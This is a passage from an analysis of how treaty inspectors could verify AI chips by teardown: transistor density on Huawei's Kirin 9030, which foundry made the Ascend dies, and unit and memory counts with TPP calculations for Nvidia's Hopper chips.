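Measurement error matters less unless the chip is close to a limit. Misreading the gate pitch by one nanometre changes the calculated density by just under 2%. That could make it hard to tell N+3 from N6, but not to tell either from Intel's original 14-nanometre process, which WikiChip lists at 44.67 million transistors per square millimetre.

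Huawei's own figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro, the version in the teardown, is much higher, at about 155 million transistors per square millimetre according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Memory is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it can push a chip's true density above the result of the formula, which covers only logic. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements show that one of the Kirin's large cache arrays stores 128 kibibytes in 0.0392 square millimetres. At six transistors per bit, that is about 160 million transistors per square millimetre, so the rest of the chip would have to be almost as dense as its cache to reach Huawei's figure. Huawei probably counts in some other way. An inspector should therefore calculate the density from measured dimensions and not accept a declared one.

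### A cut that landed in memory

Ahmad and Wagner also wanted to know whether the Kirin's graphics processor used a different cell library, so they made a cut they thought went through its logic. They were puzzled to find that each row had three fins of one electrical type and five of the other, while the logic cells elsewhere on the die had two of each. Alternate rows also faced in opposite directions. It looked like an unusual logic library.

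Elemental analysis showed that the cut had missed the graphics logic and gone through a neighboring block of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. The method was energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, in which an electron beam makes the atoms in the sample emit X-rays, whose energies show which elements are present and where. This helps to distinguish the two electrical types of transistor, because one type usually contains germanium and the other doesn't. Each SRAM cell had eight transistors instead of the more common six, and the extra pair formed a separate path for reading the stored bit.

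If nobody had noticed the mistake, the chip would have looked much less advanced than it was. The memory cell was 406 nanometres high, and using that as the logic cell height in the density formula would have given about 64 million transistors per square millimetre instead of 113 million. An experienced team made this error on a die it had already photographed and labelled. Inspectors would need to confirm where each cut had landed before using its measurements, and an operator who could choose the location might steer them to a spot with unusually large structures.

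### What the cross-sections could not establish

The misplaced cut helped in working out how SMIC had made the fins. In the processor cores, the spacing within each pair of fins was about 32 nanometres, but the gaps between pairs alternated between 78 and 88. Judging from the logic alone, SMIC could have used guide lines at two spacings, 110 and 120 nanometres, an odd and complicated choice. After comparing the logic with the memory, Ahmad and Wagner concluded that a single set of guide lines 128 nanometres apart, with that spacing divided by four, explained both. However, 78 and 88 are not whole multiples of 32, so this reconstruction is plausible but less certain than the pitches themselves.

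They calculated that the Kirin's fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on the Helio G99. These ratios come from a handful of cuts through structures a few nanometres across, so they consider the difference between the two chips more reliable than the absolute values. In the Kirin's middle and upper metal layers, they found pitches of 80 to 82, 128 and 148 nanometres, but warn that areas with denser wiring might contain others. Sparse wiring can also distort a measurement. The M2 wires in their N6 sample were about 43 nanometres apart, but they think the real pitch is 40, because a wire missing from the pattern raises the average spacing.

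A cross-section doesn't show what kind of light the fab used either. Modern fabs print with deep ultraviolet light or with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength can produce finer lines in a single exposure. SMIC has no access to EUV machines because of export controls. TSMC uses them for N6, but Ahmad and Wagner decline to say which layers of the N6 chip were printed with EUV. They can, however, infer how many times the fab divided its guide lines. In the Kirin's M0 layer, the wire widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which is consistent with two rounds of division. The M1 and M2 wires are consistent with one. A treaty that prohibited EUV lithography would therefore need factory inspections, because a cross-section of the chip would not prove a violation.

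### Which dimensions a treaty should name

The title of Ahmad and Wagner's article refers to a comparison they call cherry-picked. The Kirin's M0 pitch is 32.5 nanometres, about 10% smaller than the 36 nanometres on Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process. SMIC is ahead of Intel on that measure, but its N+3 process is 38% less dense than 18A's high-density library.

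The M0 wires on 18A can be further apart because the chip receives its power from the back. On most chips, power wires and signal wires share the space above the transistors. Intel moved the power wires beneath the transistors, which left more room on the front. The process can produce an M0 pitch of 32 nanometres, but Panther Lake mostly uses high-performance cells, which don't need it. As Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* also points out, 18A has a newer type of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel. It has no fins, so a limit on fin pitch would not apply to it.

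Choosing a different single dimension would not have helped much. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, but N+3's M1 pitch is a third tighter and its M3 pitch is 10% looser, even though the two processes differ in density by only 5%.

If a treaty sets its limit at a node as old as 28 nanometres, the type of transistor is enough. Fins first appeared in chips made on Intel's 22-nanometre process, so one clear image of them would show that a die was on the restricted side. Distinguishing 7 from 5 nanometres takes more information, so a treaty with a limit in that range should specify the gate pitch, the height of the densest logic cells on the die, the type of diffusion break and the formula that combines them. It could use the M0 pitch as supporting evidence, because an unexpected value would be a reason to cut another cross-section.

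Bohr sensibly recommends reporting the size of a memory cell separately, but the treaty would have to specify which kind of cell. Ahmad and Wagner measured an eight-transistor cell at 0.0463 square micrometres and estimate 0.0260 for the six-transistor cell used in large caches. They would have needed another cut to measure the six-transistor cell.

Specifying the densest cells matters because a chip with large cells may come from a process that can also make small ones. An inspector would usually have reason to suspect this from the gate pitch and the transistor type. The inspector should cut through several logic blocks and base the result on the densest.

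### How far others have confirmed the figures

SemiAnalysis sells teardowns, and Ahmad and Wagner's article advertises its laboratory throughout, so independent evidence is important. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had identified the process six months earlier from its own measurements. It also judged N+3 to be considerably less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner likewise put N+3's density about 18% below the figure they associate with TSMC's N5. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis are competitors, so neither has a reason to cover up the other's mistakes.

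TechInsights has published its identification of the process but not the dimensions. It offers subscribers a full process analysis from March 2026, and its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes a later study that measured the fin pitch, the gate pitch and the pitch of every metal layer. The public evidence from a second laboratory therefore supports the name of the process and its approximate rank, but does not confirm the values of 57, 228 and 32.5 nanometres.

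Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch 9.5% smaller on N+3 than on N+2, which implies a reduction from 63 to 57 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* concluded that the fin and gate pitches had hardly changed, but it based this on TechInsights' description of N+3 as a "scaled extension" of N+2. The measurement is better evidence than an interpretation of that phrase.

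Photographs of the dies provide a rough check. If the gate pitch shrank from 63 to 57 nanometres and the cell height from 252 to 228, a cell with the same layout should be 18% smaller in area on N+3. The 128-kibibyte cache array shrank by 18% between the previous chip, the Kirin 9020, and the Kirin 9030. The photograph of the older chip came from another analyst, Kurnal. The match is encouraging, but Ahmad and Wagner note that the memory cells on N+2 were unusually large, so part of the reduction may not be due to the smaller pitches.

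Anyone who doubts the numbers can buy a Mate 80 and repeat the cross-sections. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list" in October 2025, as The Express Tribune reported, but a laboratory doesn't need Huawei's cooperation to examine a phone from a shop. An inspector might have much more trouble obtaining a processor that an operator installs only in its own data centres.

### Two dies in one stack

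The process node of Huawei's next processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, is harder to identify. The chip went on sale in September 2026 and Huawei did not announce its node, according to *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026). Photographs by Kurnal Insights, described by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, show two stacked dies of about 121 square millimetres each, one containing the logic and the other the memory. One commentator concluded from the photographs that SMIC had made the logic die on N+3 and the memory die on the older N+2, but only a cross-section of each die could confirm this.

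Stacking also makes densities harder to compare. Huawei claims 238 million transistors per square millimetre for the new chip, 55% more than for the Kirin 9030 Pro. Ahmad and Wagner explain that Huawei measures a stacked chip's density over the area of the package, so a second layer of transistors raises the figure even if neither die has become denser. If the 238 million includes both dies, the average is 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, less than the 155 million Huawei claims for the older chip's single die. Under a limit on density per unit of package area, the new processor would count as far more advanced than the old one, even if SMIC had made the logic of both on the same process.

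## Huawei's Ascend accelerators: finding which foundry made a die

An inspector can't always tell which foundry made a chip from its process node. SemiAnalysis measured almost the same density for SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6. The foundry would matter if an agreement barred a company from supplying certain customers, or required all AI chips to come from monitored factories. US export controls already limit whom TSMC can supply. Since 15 September 2020, it has needed a US licence to ship any chip to Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI processors. TechInsights has since opened several Ascend products, and its findings contradicted the usual view of who made them.

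### The inference from die size

TSMC made the main die of the original Ascend 910 on N7+, a 7-nanometre-class process that uses EUV light for a few layers. Most observers assumed that SMIC made its successor, the 910B. The public evidence came from die photographs by an analyst who posts as Kurnalsalts. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the 910 had 32 compute units on 456 square millimetres, while the 910B had only 25 on 666. Either SMIC's process fitted fewer transistors into the same area, or Huawei had greatly enlarged each compute unit. Tom's Hardware thought the second unlikely.

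The change of process probably doesn't explain all of the difference in die area. The 910B has 26.6 square millimetres of die for each compute unit, and the 910 has 14.3. For the process alone to explain this, SMIC's transistors would have had to be little more than half as densely packed as TSMC's. The density formula used for the Kirin 9030 puts SMIC's N+2 process only about 14% below TSMC's N6. The earlier N+1 process, which Tom's Hardware had in mind, may have been less dense than N+2, but probably not by enough. So Huawei probably changed the design too, and either foundry could have made a redesigned die. Epoch AI, a research institute, later gave the same area, about 665 square millimetres, for the logic dies in the Ascend 910C, and noted that many of them reportedly came from TSMC.

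### Comparing a die with known samples

Foundries differ in many small ways even at the same node, so analysts compare a die with samples whose maker they know. They compare the metal stack, including the number of wiring layers, their thickness and the spacing of the wires in each. The M1 wires, for example, are much closer together on N+3 than on N6, so analysts can tell the two processes apart from one cross-section. The number of layers varies between chips from one foundry because the designer decides how many thick upper layers to include, but the lowest layers stay much the same. Analysts also compare the dimensions of the standard cells and memory cells.

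Markings are easier to read but weaker evidence. The designer supplies the text in a die's upper metal, which usually identifies the design and its version. A company that orders through an intermediary has good reason to leave its name out. The code on the outside of a package often gives the year and week of assembly, but anyone with the right equipment can print a new one.

The clearest documented match concerns the Kirin 9006C, the processor in Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop. When the laptop was released in late 2023, commentators wondered whether a Chinese foundry had reached 5 nanometres. TechInsights found in *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* that the die had the same metal stack and process node as the Kirin 9000, a phone processor that TSMC had made for Huawei before the restrictions. The package was also similar and dated from the last full week of August 2020. TechInsights concluded with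 "high confidence" that TSMC had made the chip.

The date and the metal stack support each other. A die can't be newer than its package, so this one had left the fab by the end of August 2020, about two weeks before the restrictions began. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from a Washington think tank, dates the start of SMIC's 7-nanometre production to July 2021, so SMIC could hardly have made a more advanced die a year earlier. A 2023 package date would have been much less useful, because a company can store dies for years before packaging them. The metal stack would still have pointed to TSMC, but the die could have left the fab before or after the restrictions.

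TechInsights also had suitable samples for the Ascend dispute. Its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers the metal stack and memory cells of the original 910, a known TSMC product. For SMIC, it had the Kirin 9000S. SMIC had copied an earlier TSMC process, according to heise online's *Surprise*, but TechInsights could still clearly attribute the 9000S to SMIC. An analyst needs samples from every plausible foundry, because a resemblance to one foundry's chips proves little if another foundry's chips look the same.

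Even a good match identifies only the process, not the plant, because a foundry may run the same process in several plants. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, describe a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and runs, and say that Huawei works with SMIC on process technology. A die from one of those factories might match SMIC's samples or none of the reference samples. If an agreement distinguished between factories, inspectors would need a reference chip from each and might still need production records.

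### The TSMC die in an Atlas card

In 2024 TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its AI processor for analysis. *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (Bloomberg, 2024) reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made 910B in "at least one" accelerator, citing unnamed people who described an unpublished report. *Exclusive-TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (Freifeld, 2024) cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said only that the chip appeared to be TSMC's. TechInsights declined to comment. The Japan Times (2024) cited a source who identified the product as the 910B.

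TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analysed the package and die of a 910B in 2024, but it offers the results only to subscribers. Outsiders know its conclusion but not which dimensions it compared or how closely they matched.

Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions and had never launched a 910B. Heise found no official documentation for the chip or the card, although Huawei had reportedly been selling such systems to Chinese companies since 2022. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and had itself contacted the US Department of Commerce. According to Freifeld, it did so after TechInsights told it about the die.

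Heise listed three explanations: Huawei was using old stock, TSMC was still making chips for it directly or through a third party, or SMIC had copied TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. Comparing metal stacks and cells can test the third explanation but can't readily separate the first two, because dies that TSMC made on the same process in 2020 and 2024 would look much the same. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* said old stock was possible but doubted that Huawei had enough to sell more than half a million processors in 2024. The article also said that Huawei could not have slipped such a complex design past TSMC. Heise agreed, unless the 910B was an extensive new development that TSMC would not connect with the 910. The area per compute unit suggests that the 910B was such a development.

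The answer came from company records. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Taiwan's economic ministry, TSMC had told the ministry about an incident with a long-standing client and shipments had stopped on 11 October 2024. Later reports named the intermediary as Sophgo, which had not told TSMC it would resell the dies to Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government sanctioned the company. A year later, TSMC said of the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024: "Shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then." In saying this, TSMC treated the die as its own product and implied that it had kept making it until 2024. The statement is better public evidence than the original leak, and it makes both old stock from 2020 and a SMIC copy unlikely. It doesn't show when the die in the Atlas card left the fab.

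### Two memory makers in the Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C combines two 910B dies in one package. TechInsights examined multiple samples in 2025 and concluded that TSMC had made the dies, according to a TechInsights statement reported in Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The measurements behind this attribution are not public. TSMC replied that the hardware appeared to contain the same die as in 2024, not a newer one or one from a more advanced process.

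The samples also contained HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. One sample had Samsung stacks and another had SK Hynix stacks, so a laboratory that opened only one 910C would have missed one of the two suppliers. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei had obtained the memory. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it complied with US export rules and had no business with the companies named. Huawei did not reply during a week-long Chinese holiday.

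The memory's identity is consistent with these statements. The United States did not restrict sales of such memory to China as a whole until December 2024, and other buyers could have passed it on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung had sent 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the restrictions and their enforcement. They also describe later shipments of non-functional chips with HBM attached. Tracing any of these routes would require sales records and serial numbers, since a stack looks the same whichever way it reached Huawei.

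According to American Affairs, China listed TechInsights as an unreliable entity because it had reported that TSMC made Huawei's designs through a third party. Some of the commercial laboratories that inspectors rely on will probably face similar pressure.

### Why the choice of sample matters

Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, like TSMC, made 910B dies, and that only about 20% of SMIC's were fully functional. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei now had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the figure above 2.9 million and say that Huawei's shipments include dies from both foundries. The CSIS figures rest on unnamed sources, and those from Patel and colleagues are a research firm's estimates. A teardown could not supply these figures, because it shows who made the die being examined but not how many others exist.

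The share of dies from each foundry is especially uncertain. In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis described the supply from TSMC as "relatively low volume" compared with SMIC's production of the 910B. A year later, Patel and colleagues, writing for the same firm, said the TSMC stockpile got Huawei through 2024 and 2025. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. With one die in each 910B and two in each 910C, those units would contain roughly 2 million dies. The stockpile could have supplied all of them, at least before losses in packaging, so we can't tell from the shipment figures how many SMIC dies Huawei used.

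If half of the cards sold under one name held SMIC dies and half held TSMC dies, a laboratory that bought a single card would be equally likely to find either. Three randomly chosen cards would all hold TSMC dies one time in eight. If only a tenth held SMIC dies, the laboratory would need 29 random cards for a 95% chance of finding a SMIC die. It would probably need more if it bought them from one dealer, because cards from the same batch are likely to hold dies from the same foundry. The operator must have no say in the selection, or it could leave out every card with a SMIC die.

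Inspectors could avoid cross-sectioning every sample. A layout drawn for one foundry's cells won't work unchanged on another foundry's process, so the TSMC and SMIC versions must have separate layouts and probably differ visibly. Once inspectors had used cross-sections to identify one die of each version, a low-magnification photograph of each remaining die might be enough to tell which version it is. They would still have to open each package, but the imaging would take much less time. They could also use package dates to pick units from different periods.

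A product name does not reliably identify the dies inside or the foundry that made them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputed CSIS's account. It said that TSMC had made only the original 910 die, that the 910B and 910C were made entirely by SMIC, and that the 910C had a single compute die. TechInsights' later teardowns contradict this for the 910C samples it opened. A treaty should therefore require operators to declare the die version and foundry for each serial number, which an inspector could then check on selected units.

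### The Ascend 950

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 raises the opposite problem, because one die has two product names. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die with different memory. Each package contains two of these dies, each about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI says that SMIC makes them on N+3 and suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies because a smaller share would have defects. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights doubted that N+3 would be viable for data-centre chips, because too few would work. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei did not name the foundry when it announced the 950, and no laboratory appears to have published a teardown that would settle the question.

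A teardown to find which foundry made the Ascend 950's die could use the Kirin 9030 as a good known sample. Two cross-sections of the 950 could show whether its dimensions match the Kirin's. To identify the 950PR's memory, Epoch AI has had to rely on a purported photograph of the chip. The memory modules in the photograph seem too far from the compute dies to be HBM, whose thousands of connections have to be short.

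The 910C also remains in production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could build about 430,000 more in 2026 from its remaining stock of Samsung memory and smuggled HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. A 910C made late in 2026 may therefore contain SMIC dies, even though the samples TechInsights opened in 2025 contained TSMC dies.

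## Nvidia's Hopper chips: counting compute units and memory interfaces

To check a limit on performance or memory bandwidth, an inspector has to count a chip's compute units and memory interfaces, because knowing the process node and foundry isn't enough to work out the chip's speed. Nvidia's Hopper generation is a good test of what this count can show, because the company sells one die design, GH100, as several products whose official speeds differ by a factor of almost seven. They include the H100, the H200 and the H20, a slower version for the Chinese market.

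### Finding repeated blocks in a photograph

A designer who needs a hundred compute units draws one and copies it, sometimes rotating or mirroring the copies. Every copy contains the same memory arrays in the same positions, and these arrays stand out at low magnification because they look more regular than the logic around them. The analyst looks for a repeated arrangement of arrays across the die, draws a border around one instance, and counts the others.

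Nvidia released a photograph of its GP100 die at a conference in 2016. Such pictures had become rare for high-end graphics processors, according to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2016* (2016). HEXUS identified 30 dark green squares, each containing two streaming multiprocessors (Nvidia's name for its compute units), for a total of 60. Four high-bandwidth memory (HBM) interfaces lie in pairs at the top and bottom of the die, and four links to other processors lie on the left. Memory interfaces repeat along the edges of the die, so an analyst can count them the same way as compute units.

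Two later dies show that the method still works on denser chips. 3DTested's *IR Photographer Shares Die Shots of Nvidia 3000 Series GA102 Silicon* describes infrared photographs of a gaming processor, on which an annotator marked seven clusters of 12 compute units, or 84 in all. Silicon lets infrared light through, so a camera can photograph the circuit from the back of the die, where no metal layers block the view. Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* describes a similar picture, annotated by Kurnal, of Nvidia's largest gaming die, which has cache in the middle and 12 clusters around it.

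These annotators knew from Nvidia's specifications what they should find. An inspector with an undeclared chip could count the blocks just as easily, but would have to work out whether they did arithmetic, stored data or did something else. *Hardware Acceleration of Progressive Refinement Radiosity using Nvidia RTX* (2023) notes that the parts of a compute unit can also be identified on the die of an earlier Nvidia generation, but it too relies on Nvidia's diagrams.

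### What the photographs of two phone chips left out

Huawei's Kirin 9020 and 9030 are useful here because analysts have both photographed the dies and measured the speed of working phones. Ahmad and Wagner compared the photographs and found that the graphics processor went from four compute units to six, the medium-sized processor cores went from three to four, and the AI block gained a third core. The system-level cache, which the chip's different blocks share, has four banks, and each grew from 16 memory arrays to 24. Each array holds 128 kibibytes, so the cache grew from 8 to 12 mebibytes. An analyst who knows how much one array holds can calculate memory capacity directly from the number of arrays.

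Counting compute units only partly explains the increase in speed. Having six units instead of four should make the graphics processor 50% faster, and its 11% higher clock frequency raises the expected gain to 67%. The measured gains were 70% in one benchmark and 79% in another, so the units themselves had probably improved a little too.

The processor cores are a clearer example. Ahmad and Wagner could not see any design change in the smallest cores from the photographs, yet these cores did 14% more integer work per clock cycle than their predecessors. The medium-sized cores looked almost unchanged but did 17% more. Photographs also could not have shown that both types failed to hold their rated maximum frequency when running.

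### 144 units built, 132 enabled

Nvidia (2022) describes the full GH100 die as having 144 compute units, arranged in eight clusters of nine pairs. The die measures 814 square millimetres. Nvidia enables 132 of the units in the SXM version of the H100, which goes into large servers, and 114 in the PCIe version, which is an ordinary plug-in card.

Large dies often have a manufacturing defect, but Nvidia can still sell a die if it turns off the unit containing the defect. Disabled units remain on the die and look like the others. An inspector who photographed an H100 would therefore count all 144 compute units on the die, 9% more than the customer can use.

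The position of the disabled units varies from chip to chip, even among dies made from the same masks. Nvidia describes the PCIe version as having "7 or 8" active clusters, so some of these chips have a whole cluster disabled and others have disabled units spread over all eight. If any six of the 72 pairs can be off in an SXM chip, there are about 156 million possible patterns.

The H200 has 132 enabled compute units, the same number as the H100, according to *GBEES-GPU* (2025), which compares the speed of a simulation on several Nvidia processors. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives both chips the same die area and the same 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. An image of the die would not distinguish them, because they differ in the memory beside it.

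Nvidia has not disclosed how many compute units the H20 has. *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* (Mujtaba) reported 78, based on a result in the database of the benchmark program Geekbench. Such programs normally get this count from the chip's driver software, so an operator who controlled the driver could change the reported number.

### Calculating TPP from the die

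The number of units is one of several factors in a chip's TPP:

TPP = units × multiply-adds per unit per clock cycle × 2 × clock frequency × bit length

For the H100, the TPP is 132 × 2,048 × 2 × 1.83 billion × 16, or about 15,830 trillion. The usual figure of 15,824 is slightly lower because it is calculated from a rounded speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If all 144 units worked at this clock frequency, the TPP would be about 17,300.

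The figure of 2,048 follows from published speeds. *TileLens* (2026), a study that simulates a chip like the H200, assumes 132 units at 2.0 gigahertz and a speed of 1,081 trillion operations a second. That is 4,096 operations per unit per cycle, or 2,048 multiply-adds, since each counts as two operations. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), which describes a German university's machine, gives the H100's speed as 989.4 trillion operations a second, which implies a clock frequency of 1.83 gigahertz.

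| Factor | H100 | How an inspector can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Units built | 144 | Photograph of the whole die |
| Units enabled | 132 | Running the chip, or possibly reading its fuses |
| Multiply-adds per unit per cycle | 2,048 | Detailed imaging of one unit gives the maximum; running the chip gives the rate in use |
| Bit length | 16 | Detailed imaging of one unit, or running the chip |
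| Clock frequency | 1.83 GHz | Running the chip |

Imaging one unit in detail takes much less work than extracting the whole chip's netlist. The 144 units share the die with cache and interfaces, so each must be smaller than 5.7 square millimetres. At five nanometres a pixel, a microscope that records ten million pixels a second would need at most six and a half hours for each layer. The analyst could then reconstruct the unit's netlist, count the multipliers and determine how many bits wide their inputs are. The analyst would also need to check the control logic, because a multiplier that accepts new numbers only every other cycle performs half as many multiplications as one that accepts them every cycle. The photograph of the whole die would show whether the other 143 units look the same.

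An inspector needs this step because a compute unit can do a different amount of work from one in an earlier chip. The H100's predecessor, the A100, also has four tensor cores (the circuits that multiply matrices) in each compute unit. Its 108 units, 1.41-gigahertz clock and speed of 312 trillion operations a second imply that each unit does 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle, half as many as in the H100. The number of tensor cores is also an unreliable guide to a chip's speed. According to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture*, Hopper has 576 of them, while Nvidia's Volta, two generations earlier, had 672.

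The same die has very different official speeds depending on which product it goes into.

| Product | Units enabled | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 132 | 989 | 15,824 |
| H200 | 132 | 989 | 15,824 |
| H100 NVL | 132 | 835 | 13,360 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 756 | 12,096 |
| H20 | 78 (unconfirmed) | 148 | 2,368 |

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) describes the NVL version, which has as many enabled units as the SXM version but is 16% slower. If the units do the same work per cycle, its official speed corresponds to a clock of only 1.54 gigahertz. Nvidia's preliminary figure for the PCIe version in 2022 was 800 trillion operations a second. Its later datasheet implies 756 trillion, with the same number of units.

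An inspector could also overestimate the chip's TPP by using the speed on the datasheet. The datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the SXM version, but this assumes that half the numbers in one of the matrices are zeros, which the chip can skip. According to the Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, the speed without this shortcut is half as high. The official TPP uses the lower speed. The higher one would give a TPP of almost 32,000, far above the US limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review.

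Running the chip doesn't necessarily produce the official figure either. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that an H200 with a 600-watt power limit ran at close to 1.98 gigahertz for light work, but at only 1.5 to 1.6 for the large matrix multiplications a language model uses to process its input. At those lower frequencies, 132 units can reach a TPP of 13,000 to 13,800 at most. A laboratory that measured sustained speed under such a power limit would underestimate the theoretical peak by 13 to 18%. A better method would be to measure the rate per cycle with short test programs, as researchers did in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), and multiply it by the highest frequency the chip will accept.

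### Counting memory connections

Each HBM3-class stack has 1,024 data connections, or pins. Nvidia describes GH100 as having twelve 512-bit memory controllers, enough for six stacks and 6,144 data bits. As with the compute units, not all of them are always in use. The standard H100 has five stacks and ten active controllers. Bandwidth in gigabytes per second is the number of data bits multiplied by the rate per pin in gigabits per second, divided by eight.

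| Chip | Data bits in use | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Rate per pin (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, 94 GB, in Otus | 6,144 | 2,446 | 3.2 |
| H100 SXM, 80 GB | 5,120 | 3,350 | 5.2 |
| H20 | 6,144 | 4,000 | 5.2 |
| H200 | 6,144 | 4,800 | 6.25 |
| At the US limit | 6,144 | 6,500 | 8.5 |

For the H200 and H20, the width is inferred. *GBEES-GPU* lists a memory clock of 3.201 gigahertz for the H200, and HBM transfers two bits per pin in each cycle. At that rate, six stacks would deliver about 4,920 gigabytes a second, within 3% of the official figure, while five would deliver about 4,100. The H20's 96 gigabytes and 4,000 gigabytes a second are consistent with six stacks of 16 gigabytes running at the H100's rate.

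The chips in the Otus machine have the same memory width as the H200 but half its bandwidth, because they use an older type of HBM. Measuring width alone therefore can't show whether a chip complies with a limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 would reach that limit if its memory ran 35% faster, with the same number of stacks and controllers.

The type of memory narrows the range considerably. Manufacturers rate each memory part for a maximum speed, so an inspector who identifies the part can multiply that speed by the interface width to get the maximum bandwidth the manufacturer guarantees. Ahmad and Wagner identified the memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro as a Samsung part rated at 9.6 gigabits a second per pin. An operator might run a part above its rating, but errors and heat limit how far. The inspector also has to identify the generation of HBM, because HBM4 has 2,048 data connections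 per stack, twice as many as HBM3.

An inspector can count the memory stacks without imaging the processor die, because they are visible once the package is open. X-rays may make even opening the package unnecessary. Ahmad and Wagner used X-ray computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-ray pictures, to estimate the dimensions of memory dies inside another version of the Kirin 9030. The inspector would have to confirm that every stack is memory, since a manufacturer may fill an empty position with plain silicon to keep the package flat. The die photograph is still useful for showing how many stacks the processor could support if someone repackaged it.

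### The H20's missing performance

Mujtaba gives the H20's 16-bit speed as 148 trillion operations a second, and *FlashMLA-ETAP* (2025), which adapts AI software to the chip, uses the same number. This is 15% of the H100's speed. Disabling units can't account for the whole reduction, because the H20's 78 units would reach 585 trillion operations a second at the H100's rate and clock frequency, about four times the H20's official speed.

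The reductions also differ between number formats. In a Tom's Hardware comparison, 32-bit arithmetic falls from 67 trillion to 44 trillion operations a second, and 64-bit arithmetic falls from 34 trillion to 1 trillion. Turning off whole compute units would have reduced both by the same factor. So Nvidia must have restricted certain kinds of arithmetic inside the units still on, and a photograph of the die would not show this. Even a complete netlist of one unit would show only what its circuits could do without the restriction.

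The 32-bit figure also casts some doubt on the reported number of units. Each Hopper unit can do 128 multiply-adds a cycle in that format. At the H100's top frequency of 1.98 gigahertz, a chip would need 87 units to reach 44 trillion operations a second. With 78 units, it would need a clock of 2.2 gigahertz. The Geekbench entry may have come from an early sample, or Nvidia may have calculated its figure differently.

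The choice of test also matters a great deal. The H20's Geekbench score was 29% below that of an H100 with 132 units, but its official speed in 16-bit matrix arithmetic is 85% lower. The benchmark probably makes little use of the tensor cores, whose speed was reduced the most. A laboratory that relied on it would greatly overestimate the H20's AI performance. A laboratory could also underestimate a chip if the operator slowed down just the operations it expected an inspector to test.

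The H20 also has a low performance density, because the idle circuits still count as die area. A TPP of 2,368 on 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The same die would have a density of about 21 if every unit were enabled and ran unrestricted at 1.83 gigahertz. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* says Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the US limits on both performance and density.

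### Fuses and firmware

Manufacturers usually disable parts of a chip with fuses, tiny elements that can be set only once. Depending on the design, a strong current breaks or alters a thin conducting link, or a high voltage punctures an insulating layer to form a connection. Circuits on the die read the fuses at startup and turn off the units marked as disabled. In a comment under Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*, a reader claims, without citing evidence, that Nvidia has long disabled compute units this way and that new firmware can't restore them.

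The fuses would suit targeted analysis if the inspector knew where they were. Ten thousand fuses, each occupying a generous ten by ten micrometres, would cover one square millimetre. The microscope in the earlier example could image one layer of that area in just over an hour. A broken link should be visible once the analyst has removed the material above it. A punctured insulator is much harder to see, so the analyst might have to charge the surface with the microscope's beam and look for parts that appear brighter or darker because they are connected. There is little public evidence of how well either method would work on a processor like GH100.

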